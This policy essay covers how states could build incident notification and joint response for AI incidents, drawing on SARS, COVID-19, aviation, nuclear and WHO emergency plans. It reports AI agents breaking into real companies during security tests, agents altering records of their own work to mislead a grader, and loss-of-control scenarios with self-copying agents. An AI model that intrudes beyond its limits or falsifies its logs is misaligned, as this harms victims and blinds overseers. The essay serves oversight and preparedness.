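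### SARS, COVID-19 and Omicron

The first known case of SARS occurred in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002. According to the chronology in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, Guangdong's government informed the central government on 8 February 2003. On 10 February, ProMED, a non-governmental email service for outbreak news, carried a report of the disease. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, the health ministry in Beijing reported 300 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February. Later that month, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong, and the virus eventually spread to 29 countries.

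The province formally told Beijing 84 days after the first case, and the report to WHO came three days later. Experts from the ministry had visited Guangdong in January, so some national officials knew earlier. Scholars disagree about the cause of the delay. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* attributes it to the government's fear of political and economic consequences. *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics* puts more weight on poor surveillance and on a failure to recognise how severe the disease was. Examiners found *Chlamydia* in several early victims and wrongly concluded that the bacteria had caused the deaths. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang, in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), points to the structure of China's government.

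These explanations fit different periods. Ignorance can explain much of the silence in November and December, but not why China obstructed the entry of WHO investigators in early 2003, after it had reported the outbreak. According to *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics*, the press and the political opposition attacked Hong Kong's health department even though it had identified and reported early cases.

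China responded in 2004 with an online system that let hospitals report suspected cases of 37 diseases directly to national officials, bypassing the local bureaucracy (*HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*). The new health rules followed in 2005, and both were in place when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. On 30 December, internal notices from the city's health authority about a pneumonia of unknown cause leaked online. WHO's office in China found the authority's public statement the next day. WHO asked for verification on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January with information about 44 patients. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

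WHO learned of COVID-19 from a public website and leaked messages, about a month after the first known patients fell ill. For SARS, the delay was nearly three months. China maintains that it informed WHO promptly. Critics reply that China's answer of 3 January came after the 24-hour limit, and that Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome for days before scientists published it on 11 January. It is still unclear how much Beijing, as opposed to officials in Wuhan, knew in December. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had asked for, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier, so China was not responsible for all of the lost time.

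South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to WHO on 24 November 2021, after its scientists sequenced a specimen from 9 November. The next day, the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and the EU soon followed. South African officials complained that the world was punishing the country for being good at detecting variants. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report.

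In the model's terms, South Africa suffered almost the full L and received little A. It may have reported anyway because its scientists were used to publishing quickly, or because laboratories elsewhere would have found the variant within days. The governments that closed their borders said they needed time to vaccinate, and a short delay can save lives when hospitals are nearly full. WHO advised against blanket bans. Whatever the bans achieved, other health ministries that find an unusual sequence now have a recent example of a country that was harmed by reporting honestly.

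### Raising the chance of discovery

WHO cannot inspect or fine countries, so it relies mainly on two articles of the health regulations when a government does not report an outbreak. Article 9 lets WHO use reports from sources other than governments, such as newspapers, doctors and ProMED. It must first ask the country to verify them, and it can keep the source confidential where there is good reason. Under Article 10 the country must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours, and provide the information it has. WHO must offer to help assess the risk. If the country refuses this help and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states, so a government that stays silent risks having its outbreak disclosed anyway.

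Some evidence suggests that unofficial sources speed up outbreak reporting. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* found that the public learned of outbreaks about ten days earlier when an unofficial source reported them first. The difference was not statistically significant, probably because the sample was small. Governments also became significantly faster over the study period, which began in 1996. Countries with more internet access and a freer press tend to have shorter delays, but they often have better laboratories too, which may partly explain the difference.

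Both articles leave WHO dependent on the government's cooperation for almost everything after the first rumour. In January 2020 WHO received an answer within two days but could not check whether it was complete.

### Limiting the losses

The health regulations also try to reduce L. Article 43 lets countries go beyond WHO's advice during an outbreak, but their measures must be based on science and not restrict travel and trade more than reasonable alternatives would. A country that significantly interferes with traffic, for example by refusing entry for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

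Many governments ignore these limits. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, dozens of countries went beyond WHO's advice, including Canada and Australia, which stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries. WHO advised against travel restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency, but by April 2020 nearly every country had imposed some. The regulations contain no penalty for this. Each government answers to its own voters, who will blame it for an imported epidemic but not for another country's lost exports. Some restrictions were good policy. New Zealand and Australia kept COVID-19 largely out for many months by closing their borders, so a stricter Article 43 might have led to more deaths there.

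Increasing A may be more realistic. Wealthy countries could agree in advance to send vaccines, money and laboratory help to any country that reports early and loses trade as a result. In the table above, raising A from 10 to 40 lowers the required q from 0.6 to 0.4, the same effect as halving the losses. Raising A also does not depend on other governments keeping their borders open.

Confidentiality can also limit the losses. The nuclear notification treaty lets a state require other governments to keep some of its information confidential, and WHO normally does not publish notices at first. This can protect a country from market panic, but not from border closures by the governments that receive the notice.

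### No-blame investigation in aviation

Aviation separates accident investigation from punishment. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), requires the state where an aircraft crashes to promptly notify the states where it was registered, operated, designed and built. Those states can send representatives to the investigation. Its sole objective is to prevent further accidents, though courts can assign blame or liability in separate proceedings. The annex also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it would do to future investigations.

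A crashed airliner is hard to hide, so q is close to 1 even without a reporting rule. Annex 13 mainly secures candour about causes. A small mistake that only the pilot noticed is a better comparison for a concealed event. If q is 0.05 and the other starting values stay the same, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 1,700, or seventeen times the loss from reporting, to make reporting the better choice. No regulator could impose that for a minor slip. It is far easier to reduce the reporter's own losses below the value of the help, because reporting is then the better choice at any q.

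Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, waives fines for inadvertent violations that they report within ten days, according to the AI company TinyFish. Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders get no protection. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a private pilot describes filing a report after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction and the pilot clipped a corner of restricted airspace. The pilot argues that a confidential system for AI will succeed only if the public can see the lessons.

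SAFE, a reporting scheme for AI companies proposed weeks after the Hugging Face breach, borrows some of this. A company would tell the affected organisation immediately, file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. TinyFish criticises the scheme because reports would go to the alliance behind it instead of an independent body, and because it gives companies that disclose no legal protection. A company with an incident to hide would have little reason to join.

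*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by the research institute IAPS, combines a reward for reporting with a penalty for failing to report. Developers would pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they reported in good faith. The penalty would be easier to collect because the developer would already have handed over the money, but someone would still have to discover that the developer had failed to report.

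### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

The climate games that Mengesha cites come from *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), in which the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had students play in groups of ten for real money. Each player could contribute to a common effort, and everyone in the group lost a large sum if the total fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

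When players knew that the threshold was 150 units, most groups reached it. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units, groups contributed much less and fell far short of what they needed to be safe.

A simplified calculation explains the difference. Suppose a unit costs a player 1 euro, disaster costs each player 15 euros, and the others have contributed 149 units. If the threshold is known to be 150, the last unit saves that player 15 euros. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player and 1.50 euros to the whole group. No individual then has a reason to pay for the unit, even though the group would gain from it. In a later experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg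 found that cooperation often recovered when they narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough.

Mengesha attributes the collapse to players no longer expecting others to act. That is part of the explanation, but in the calculation a player would hold back even if it knew the others' contributions.

The experiments bear on notification only indirectly. They required players to pool small contributions, whereas a single notice from one government can be enough. The players also had nothing to hide and faced no penalty for concealment. The closest parallel is the shared cost of surveillance, such as monitoring stations or staff who read agents' logs, where each country can hope that others will pay. The finding on uncertain losses is mildly encouraging for AI, because nobody knows how bad a loss of control would be. It suggests that states could cooperate without agreeing on the size of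 the danger if they agreed on a clear threshold. However, students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how governments would behave.

### Who can discover an AI incident

Other countries can detect a reactor accident from radioactive material carried on the wind, but the evidence of an AI incident is mostly in the developer's logs. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms themselves, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

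Victims are the most obvious outside source. Hugging Face announced its own breach before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. But a victim may not realise that an intruder was an AI agent, or may not notice the intrusion at all, as happened with Australia's Medicare portal. Small organisations with few security staff are the least likely to notice.

Cloud providers can see unusual network traffic and receive complaints about abuse, but contracts and privacy rules limit how far they can look into a customer's work. Some have also invested heavily in the developers they host, and Google, itself an AI developer, runs its own data centres. An external evaluator that runs a test can see much more of what the agents did. But the developer usually pays the evaluator, and the evaluator may have made the mistake itself, in which case disclosure would harm both. Researchers can search public websites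 for traces of what agents did, if the agents left any.

Suppose a victim has a 20 per cent chance of exposing an incident, an evaluator 30 per cent, and researchers and cloud providers 10 per cent each. If these chances are independent, q is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.55, slightly below the 0.6 in the starting example. Protecting evaluators who go to a regulator could raise their chance to 50 per cent and q to about 0.68, which would be enough.

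These people need somewhere to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* would accept reports from users, victims and others who know of an incident, as well as from companies. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) likewise propose combining several channels, including one for the public. An international body for AI could have a power like WHO's under Article 9 to put such a report to the developer's government and require an answer within a day. It would receive many mistaken reports, since people often blame AI for ordinary software faults.

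### Google's delayed disclosure

In May 2026, the security firm Irregular was testing the hacking skills of Google's Gemini model. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular had meant to keep the model offline, but it had internet access by mistake. Gemini got into one real company's system by guessing passwords and entered two others with credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped in all three cases once it identified the targets as real.

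Irregular says it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google did not disclose the incidents publicly at that point, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached the company. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, which Irregular attributes to the same security problems.

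Google's reason was that it did not consider the episode misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and said the model had acted appropriately. Google says that it contacted the affected companies, that no damage occurred and that Irregular has changed its procedures. If so, the people who most needed to know were told, and Google's conduct was better than the headlines suggested. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini.

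The explanation is still a poor basis for deciding what to disclose. A company whose password an AI has guessed has the same problem whether the AI was disobedient or confused. Under the sample clause above, the break-ins would be notifiable because an AI system entered outside systems without instruction, whatever Google thought of the model's motives. If the developer classifies the event first, it has the same discretion as a state deciding under the nuclear treaty whether its own radioactive release is significant.

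The delay fits the formula. Google had already informed those affected, so a public statement would have brought it little help, and no US federal law clearly required one. With A and K both at zero, (L − A) ÷ (L + K) equals 1, so a company does better by staying silent even if discovery is very likely. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the firms with a confidential alternative, an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they use it unclear.

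### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a GovAI brief published on the day Google confirmed the incidents, Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the EU and in US states. The table relates each recommendation to the model.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on reporting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Extends the duty to events with no victim to complain | Outsiders rarely find out, so q is very low |
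| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Closes the gap that most of the 2026 break-ins fell into | The developer holds nearly all the evidence |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Makes a selective account riskier | An honest report may bring investigators to the door, which raises L |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Raises q, because a victim can trace an agent to its developer | A stolen or modified model may carry no identifier |
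| Specify which data developers must preserve | Raises q, even months later | Storage costs and users' privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Lowers L for those who report | May weaken the incentive to prevent incidents |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Raises A, since each company learns from the others | Companies will want to protect trade secrets |

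The fourth and fifth recommendations look the most valuable for an agreement between states because they make an AI incident more like a radioactive release, which leaves evidence that others can analyse. The Australian breach shows why data retention matters. OpenAI found it only by searching old records, and if the company had deleted them after a month, probably neither it nor Australia would ever have known about the breach.

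The third and sixth recommendations work against each other. A developer that expects an investigation after every candid report will write less candid reports, unless the investigators' findings stay separate from decisions about liability, as they do under Annex 13. None of the seven recommendations adds a penalty for failing to report, so the scheme depends heavily on existing fines and the safe harbour.

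### The case against safe harbours

The usual objection to leniency is that it makes companies careless. We can use the model to see when this is a serious problem. With the starting values, we assume that a safe harbour halves the losses of a developer that reports promptly, from 100 to 50. The developer is deciding whether to buy a safeguard that would lower the chance of an incident by ten percentage points.

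If q is 0.9, the developer would report even without a safe harbour, because reporting costs 90 after counting the help, while concealment costs 135 on average. The safeguard is therefore worth 9. The safe harbour lowers the cost of an incident to 40 and the value of the safeguard to 4, so a developer that would have paid 6 for the safeguard no longer does.

If q is 0.3, the developer would conceal the incident without a safe harbour, at an average cost of 45, and the safeguard would be worth 4.5. With a safe harbour, it would report the incident at a cost of 40, and the safeguard would be worth 4. The public gets the report and loses almost no prevention. Safe harbours are therefore most useful for events that outsiders are unlikely to discover, such as near misses inside a laboratory, and are a poor choice for break-ins that the victim has already noticed. The American pilots' scheme follows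 the same logic in excluding accidents.

A company might also report a played-down version of an event to gain immunity for all of it. Lawmakers can limit the protection to facts the company disclosed and withdraw it if the report was misleading. Deciding what counts as deliberate is harder. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace has usually made an honest mistake, but a developer that switches off safeguards for a test has knowingly taken a risk, even if it did not intend the result. The pilots' scheme also protects individuals who could lose their licences, whereas a large company can more easily bear a fine.

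Immunity from lawsuits would leave victims without compensation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability, immunity in return for measures such as audits and disclosure, and a no-fault scheme that pays victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. Combining immunity with the no-fault scheme would let developers report incidents without risking a lawsuit, while victims would still be compensated. Developers would have to finance the scheme, and those that cause more incidents should preferably contribute more.

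Legal protection may not be worth much to companies for now. Fischer and Presta point out that companies are mostly not liable when one of their agents breaks into a system, because the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access. A large part of L is therefore embarrassment, lost customers and the prospect of stricter regulation, which no safe harbour can remove. The protection would be more valuable if lawmakers first made developers liable for what their agents do.

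A safe harbour in one country also doesn't bind another. A Californian developer might report a break-in to the US government under a promise of leniency, and the government might forward the notice to Germany, where a regulator could use it to impose a fine. An agreement between states could bar recipients from using a first notice as evidence against whoever filed it, but still let them investigate by other means. Prosecutors would probably object, but they often wouldn't have known of the break-in without the notice.

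## Writing and rehearsing joint response procedures

A government that receives an honest and timely notice still has to respond, usually together with organisations it doesn't control. For example, an AI agent that belongs to an American developer and runs on rented servers in Ireland might break into a Kenyan company that supplies hospitals. The developer can end the agent's task, the cloud provider can switch off the servers, and the supplier can disconnect its network. If they act without consulting one another, the provider may destroy evidence that investigators need, or the supplier may reconnect while another copy of the agent is still running.

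A joint procedure sets out in advance who leads on which questions and what each party may do on its own authority. An engineer on the night shift will hesitate to shut down a big customer's servers without knowing that the company will back the decision. The procedure also defines shared terms and data formats, because a developer may call an incident "contained" once the agent's task has ended, while the supplier takes the word to mean that nobody can get in the same way again. Finally, it needs conditions for stepping up the response and for ending it, so that the hospitals know when they can rely on the supplier again.

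### The nuclear plan

The most detailed model is the IAEA's *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2017), which covers radiation emergencies from any cause, including sabotage. The IAEA introduced the plan in 2000, and 18 international organisations sponsor the 2017 edition. The state where an accident happens remains responsible for protecting people on its territory. The IAEA coordinates the international organisations, while the UN's humanitarian office leads on disaster relief and WHO on public health.

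Each organisation has tasks that match its expertise. The World Meteorological Organization predicts where the wind will carry radioactive material, ICAO warns aircraft in flight, and the Food and Agriculture Organization advises on contaminated food. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency collects the protective measures that governments outside the accident state have taken. This record could reveal that neighbouring countries are giving people near a border contradictory instructions.

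The response escalates through emergency classes. At a nuclear plant, an *alert* requires staff to assess and limit a possible loss of safety. A *facility emergency* requires protective action on the site, a *site area emergency* extends this to the immediate surroundings, and a *general emergency* requires urgent measures further out. The classes are defined by the action required, so officials can use them in the first hour, when an INES rating would still be a guess.

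In a general emergency, the IAEA posts the notice on its secure website and emails every state within 1,000 kilometres of the plant, asking each to confirm on the website that it has received the notice. Staff then telephone the states that have not confirmed. OpenAI's email to Services Australia in September 2026 went unread for 35 hours, and a similar call might have saved most of that time.

Under the plan, the IAEA assesses how the accident is likely to develop and whether the protective measures meet international standards, then discusses its conclusions with the accident state. If the two cannot agree within a reasonable time, the IAEA's director general decides what to do next. The IAEA may not publish a forecast without the state's knowledge, but the state has no explicit veto.

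No single body declares the whole emergency over. Each state decides for its own territory, the IAEA ends its response once the situation is stable, and the other organisations apply their own criteria. This suits radiation emergencies, because controls on food may have to continue for years after a reactor has cooled. It would work less well for a self-copying AI agent, since a country that reconnected its networks too early could let the agent back into other countries' networks.

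The plan records a common understanding and does not override national plans or the organisations' own rules. Each organisation pays its own costs. The plan lists additional steps for deliberate acts such as sabotage, but the entries on how Europol and Interpol would assess the situation read "not yet defined". A plan for AI incidents would need to define these assessments, because investigators may not know for days whether an AI agent acted by itself or on a criminal's instructions.

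### Registering help in advance

States can register teams and equipment in the IAEA's Response and Assistance Network (RANET), so that a country asking for help under the 1986 assistance treaty can find out who can provide it. According to the IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)*, the register covers services such as decontamination, estimates of how much radiation people have received, and analysis of soil, water and food.

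When a state asks for help, the IAEA informs the states that could provide it and may send a small team to find out what the country needs. It then writes an action plan with the requesting state and the helpers, covering costs, legal questions, leadership and dealings with the press. Once everyone has accepted the plan, the helpers set out and work under the overall direction of the requesting state. In October 2010, for example, a member of a Mexican RANET team inspected a recovered radioactive source, of a kind used to treat cancer, in San Pedro Sula, Honduras (IAEA, 2016).

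Denmark became the 30th member in 2016, and membership had reached 43 by March 2024 (Gulf Today, 2024), only about a third of the parties to the assistance treaty. Registration does not commit a country to sending anything. The United Arab Emirates has registered the services of five organisations, two of them hospitals, but it still puts each request through its own approval process.

An AI register could list forensic teams, secure computers for examining a suspect model, and people who know how to read agents' logs. A few competing companies hold much of this expertise, so the register would have to include companies, and the members would have to agree beforehand on what a rival's engineers may see.

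### WHO's emergency declarations

In health, the response steps up when WHO's director-general declares a public health emergency of international concern. The rules define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The director-general decides after consulting the country where the event is happening and a committee of outside experts, to whom that country can present its views. The committee's advice is not binding. In July 2022, the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

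A declaration comes with non-binding recommendations to governments. These expire after three months unless WHO renews them, which forces a regular review of whether the emergency still exists. WHO declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and the one for COVID-19 lasted more than three years.

Critics have often complained that WHO declares emergencies too late. WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but declared an emergency only on 8 August, after the virus had reached three more countries. One reason for such delays is that WHO had only one formal level of alarm. Declaring an emergency may provoke travel bans that harm the affected country, while not declaring one can make an event look unimportant. Countries discussed an intermediate alert when they revised the rules, but instead added a level above the existing one.

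Under the amendments in force since September 2025, an international emergency is also a "pandemic emergency" if its cause is a communicable disease and it meets all four of these conditions:

1. The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
2. It exceeds the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
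4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Because the conditions refer to high risk, WHO can act before hospitals are full. The test is still much stricter than the Annex 2 rule for notices, under which meeting two of four criteria is enough. If the director-general were 80 per cent likely to consider each condition met, and the judgements were independent, he or she would consider all four met only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The judgements are surely related in practice, but requiring every condition to be met always makes a declaration less likely.

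The new level has few consequences of its own so far. WHO must help countries obtain vaccines and medicines in any international emergency, pandemic or not. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. But the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. A set of alert levels for AI would be more useful if each level had a practical consequence from the start. One level might require cloud providers to search for copies of a model, and the next might require them to isolate any they find.

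### The EU's cyber crisis blueprint

In June 2025 the EU's member states adopted a blueprint for managing cyber crises, a non-binding recommendation that replaced one from 2017. It divides the work among technical, operational and political bodies. National response teams exchange technical information through their own network. The officials who manage cyber crises in each country meet in EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network. They combine the technical findings into a common account of the damage and propose a response. EU-CyCLONe began in 2020 and has a legal basis in the NIS2 directive. The member states' governments make the political decisions in the Council.

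An incident is large-scale under NIS2 if it causes more disruption than one member state can handle, or if it has a significant impact on at least two. For example, if criminals locked the computers of a laboratory company that serves hospitals in Belgium and France, the response teams would compare traces of the malicious software. CyCLONe would find out how many hospitals had lost their test results and how long they could manage without them. Ministers would become involved if the countries wanted to move patients across the border or accuse a foreign government of the attack.

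This division lets engineers work while CyCLONe explains their findings to politicians. But information passes through more people, and a detail such as "we have not confirmed this" can get lost. The blueprint aims to reduce this risk through common terms, secure communications and regular exercises. The EU also has a counterpart to RANET, a reserve of private security companies that can help member states on request. It comes from a separate law, the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025.

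The same bodies could handle a break-in by an AI agent, because NIS2 defines a large-scale incident by the disruption it causes, whether or not a person was behind it. They are less suited to an agent that has copied itself to servers in several countries but has not disrupted anything yet. Such an incident may not count as large-scale until it is much harder to contain.

### Who does what in an AI incident

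Companies control most of the means of stopping an AI system. The following example divides the work of responding to an agent that has acted outside its limits and affected another country. "National authority" means the authority in the developer's country.

| Action | Developer | Cloud provider | Affected organisation | National authority | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend access | Withdraws the model or the risky function, for staff as well as customers | Disables the accounts that the agent is using | Blocks the agent's logins and addresses | Orders a suspension if the developer refuses and the law allows it | Restricts the service on its own territory if necessary |
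| Stop computation | Ends the agent's runs and looks for other copies | Isolates the machines, then shuts them down | Disconnects machines that the agent has entered | Asks other providers to search for copies | Asks the same of providers on its territory |
| Preserve records | Copies logs to storage that agents cannot reach | Saves memory, disks and network records | Stops the routine deletion of access logs | Specifies what everyone must keep, and for how long | Secures evidence and sends it on by an agreed legal route |
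| Warn victims | Contacts every organisation that it knows the agent has entered | Contacts customers whose accounts or machines the agent used | Informs its own users and partners | Notifies other governments | Warns organisations on its territory and confirms that they have received the warning |
| End the response | Provides evidence that no copy is running | Confirms this for its own machines | Checks its systems before reconnecting them | Lifts its orders after consulting the others | Lifts its restrictions after consulting the others |

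Some of these actions conflict. Switching off a server erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of what the agent was doing, but waiting for a complete copy gives the agent more time. The provider can avoid most of this problem by cutting the server's network connection first, then copying the memory, then shutting the server down.

The developer's logs may also be unreliable. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) draws on investigators' accounts of an OpenAI hacking test in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined a break-in at an outside organisation. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their work, and the investigators found successful changes in roughly 7 per cent of the records they examined. The agents apparently wanted to mislead an automated grader, which never checked the records for cheating, but anyone investigating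 the break-in would still have had to work with the altered files. Developers therefore need to store logs out of the agents' reach before any incident begins.

A suspension can cover a single capability rather than a whole model. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that Google paused only Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a problem in February 2024. Narrow suspensions will become more important as hospitals and businesses come to depend on AI models, because a complete shutdown could itself cause an emergency.

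When people run their own copies of openly available software, no central operator can shut them all down, so instructions have to reach those users. The open-source agent OpenClaw, for example, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, and China's central regulators responded by restricting its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. In such cases, the first column of the table is largely empty, and the cloud providers and affected organisations have more to do.

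The choice of who should lead is also less obvious than after a reactor accident. The developer's government can usually compel the company to answer questions, which is a good reason to put that government in charge of establishing the technical facts. But it may also want to protect an important company. Each affected country should therefore decide on measures for its own territory and be able to question the developer directly. The parties should also choose a person or office beforehand to keep a common log of what each party knows and has done.

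### Emergency plans for loss of control

Researchers have begun to write plans for the worst cases. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Elika Somani and colleagues, covers how to detect a loss of control, alert others and contain the system. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also from 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues grade such events by severity and persistence. Including persistence makes sense because an agent that has done little damage but returns after each shutdown may need a larger response than one that caused an expensive fault and then stopped.

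China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidance for companies that offer generative AI. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and divides the work of handling them into the four phases that China uses for other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

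For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers restrict dangerous models, that computing providers cut off the hardware a self-copying system needs, and that companies call on outside experts they have already vetted. They also suggest that investigators afterwards look for causes without assigning blame, and that staff regularly replay past incidents and near misses. These measures are mostly proposals, and most of the paper is about prevention. It also finds that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

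A joint procedure between China and another country would have to relate China's four severity levels to the other country's categories. The two governments could avoid a long negotiation over definitions by copying the nuclear approach and naming each shared class after the action it requires, such as "search for copies" or "isolate now". Each government could then keep its own scale at home.

### Mengesha's registry of response plans

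Plans that each party writes alone may not fit together. Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would collect and compare them. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for each one. Each plan would state the threshold for action, the action, and the people and money available for it. The authority would check the plans for gaps and contradictions. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. The authority could publish the scenarios while restricting access to the plans.

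Suppose a model's weights are stolen. The developer's plan relies on the cloud provider to suspend the thief's account within an hour, but the provider's plan gives its lawyers 24 hours to approve any suspension. Under the police plan, officers would ask the provider to leave the account open so that they can watch the thief. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they could leave the developer waiting 23 hours longer than it expects and the provider with conflicting requests. A clerk could find these problems in an afternoon by comparing the three documents.

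Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act once their declared threshold was met. The bond must be large enough that acting costs less than the expected loss from not acting. Suppose shutting down servers would cost a provider 20 million dollars but save it 8 million in damage to itself, for a net cost of 12 million. If the authority has only an even chance of proving that the threshold was met, the provider's expected loss from not acting is half the bond, so the bond must exceed 24 million dollars.

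A precise plan would earn a company a better score but make a broken promise easier to prove, so companies would have a reason to write vague thresholds. The registry would therefore need a minimum standard of precision. It might also need to let a company depart from its plan if the company explains why at the time, because following the filed plan may sometimes be the wrong decision in a real emergency.

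Mengesha acknowledges several other weaknesses. The scenarios may not cover the event that actually happens. Organisations may file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out, or mistake a filed plan for readiness. Companies might lobby for narrow scenarios, and officials might broaden them to extend their own powers. Experience with voluntary promises supports some of these worries. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit had not published them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

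Rival states would also be reluctant to reveal their thresholds and weak points. Mengesha therefore suggests starting within one country, between allies or in a single industry, with compatible formats so that the registries can connect later. A first version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their decisions without operating real systems. It would be cheap and would reveal conflicts like the one over the stolen weights, even without bonds or rewards.

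### What exercises show

The IAEA tests its arrangements through three levels of ConvEx exercises. Level 1 exercises check whether contact points answer at any hour and how quickly, while level 2 exercises rehearse particular parts of the response. Level 3 exercises, held every three to five years, simulate a severe accident. The Joint Plan requires the host country to simulate a large release with effects abroad, keep the exercise going for at least 24 hours and assign someone to the preparations for a year.

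Romania hosted the latest exercise on 24 and 25 June 2025, which simulated an accident at its Cernavodă nuclear plant. The exercise lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures with Romania's, and seven countries sent teams that measured radiation from the air and on the ground. The organisers added cyber threats and a social media simulator. The NEA, an OECD agency, also practised its task of surveying governments' protective measures.

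On the closing day, before the agency had compiled participants' feedback, an IAEA director said that the exercise had demonstrated the strength of international cooperation. The IAEA's *Technical Meeting to Evaluate the Level 3 Convention Exercise (ConvEx-3) 2025* gives December as the date of the evaluation, more than five months later. The public announcements give the number of participants and describe the activities, but include no times or error rates. ConvEx-3 therefore shows that dozens of countries can follow a common procedure after a year of preparation, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a real accident on a holiday weekend.

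Health and cyber exercises have similar limits. In WHO's Exercise Polaris, on 3 and 4 April 2025, more than 15 countries and over 20 health organisations and networks responded to a fictional virus. They practised sharing emergency staff across borders, but WHO's announcement did not include response times. In the EU's Cyber Europe exercise in June 2024, over 1,000 specialists faced simulated attacks on energy companies. CyCLONe's members also hold an exercise for senior officials, called BlueOLEx. People who have met in such exercises will probably find it easier to phone one another in a crisis, which is useful even if nobody measures it.

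Exercises find serious problems, but someone then has to fix them. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe one. It had not carried out many of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. The IAEA followed up better on an earlier exercise. After Romania hosted ConvEx-3 in 2005, officials from the treaties' member states had a draft report by July and discussed its lessons together.

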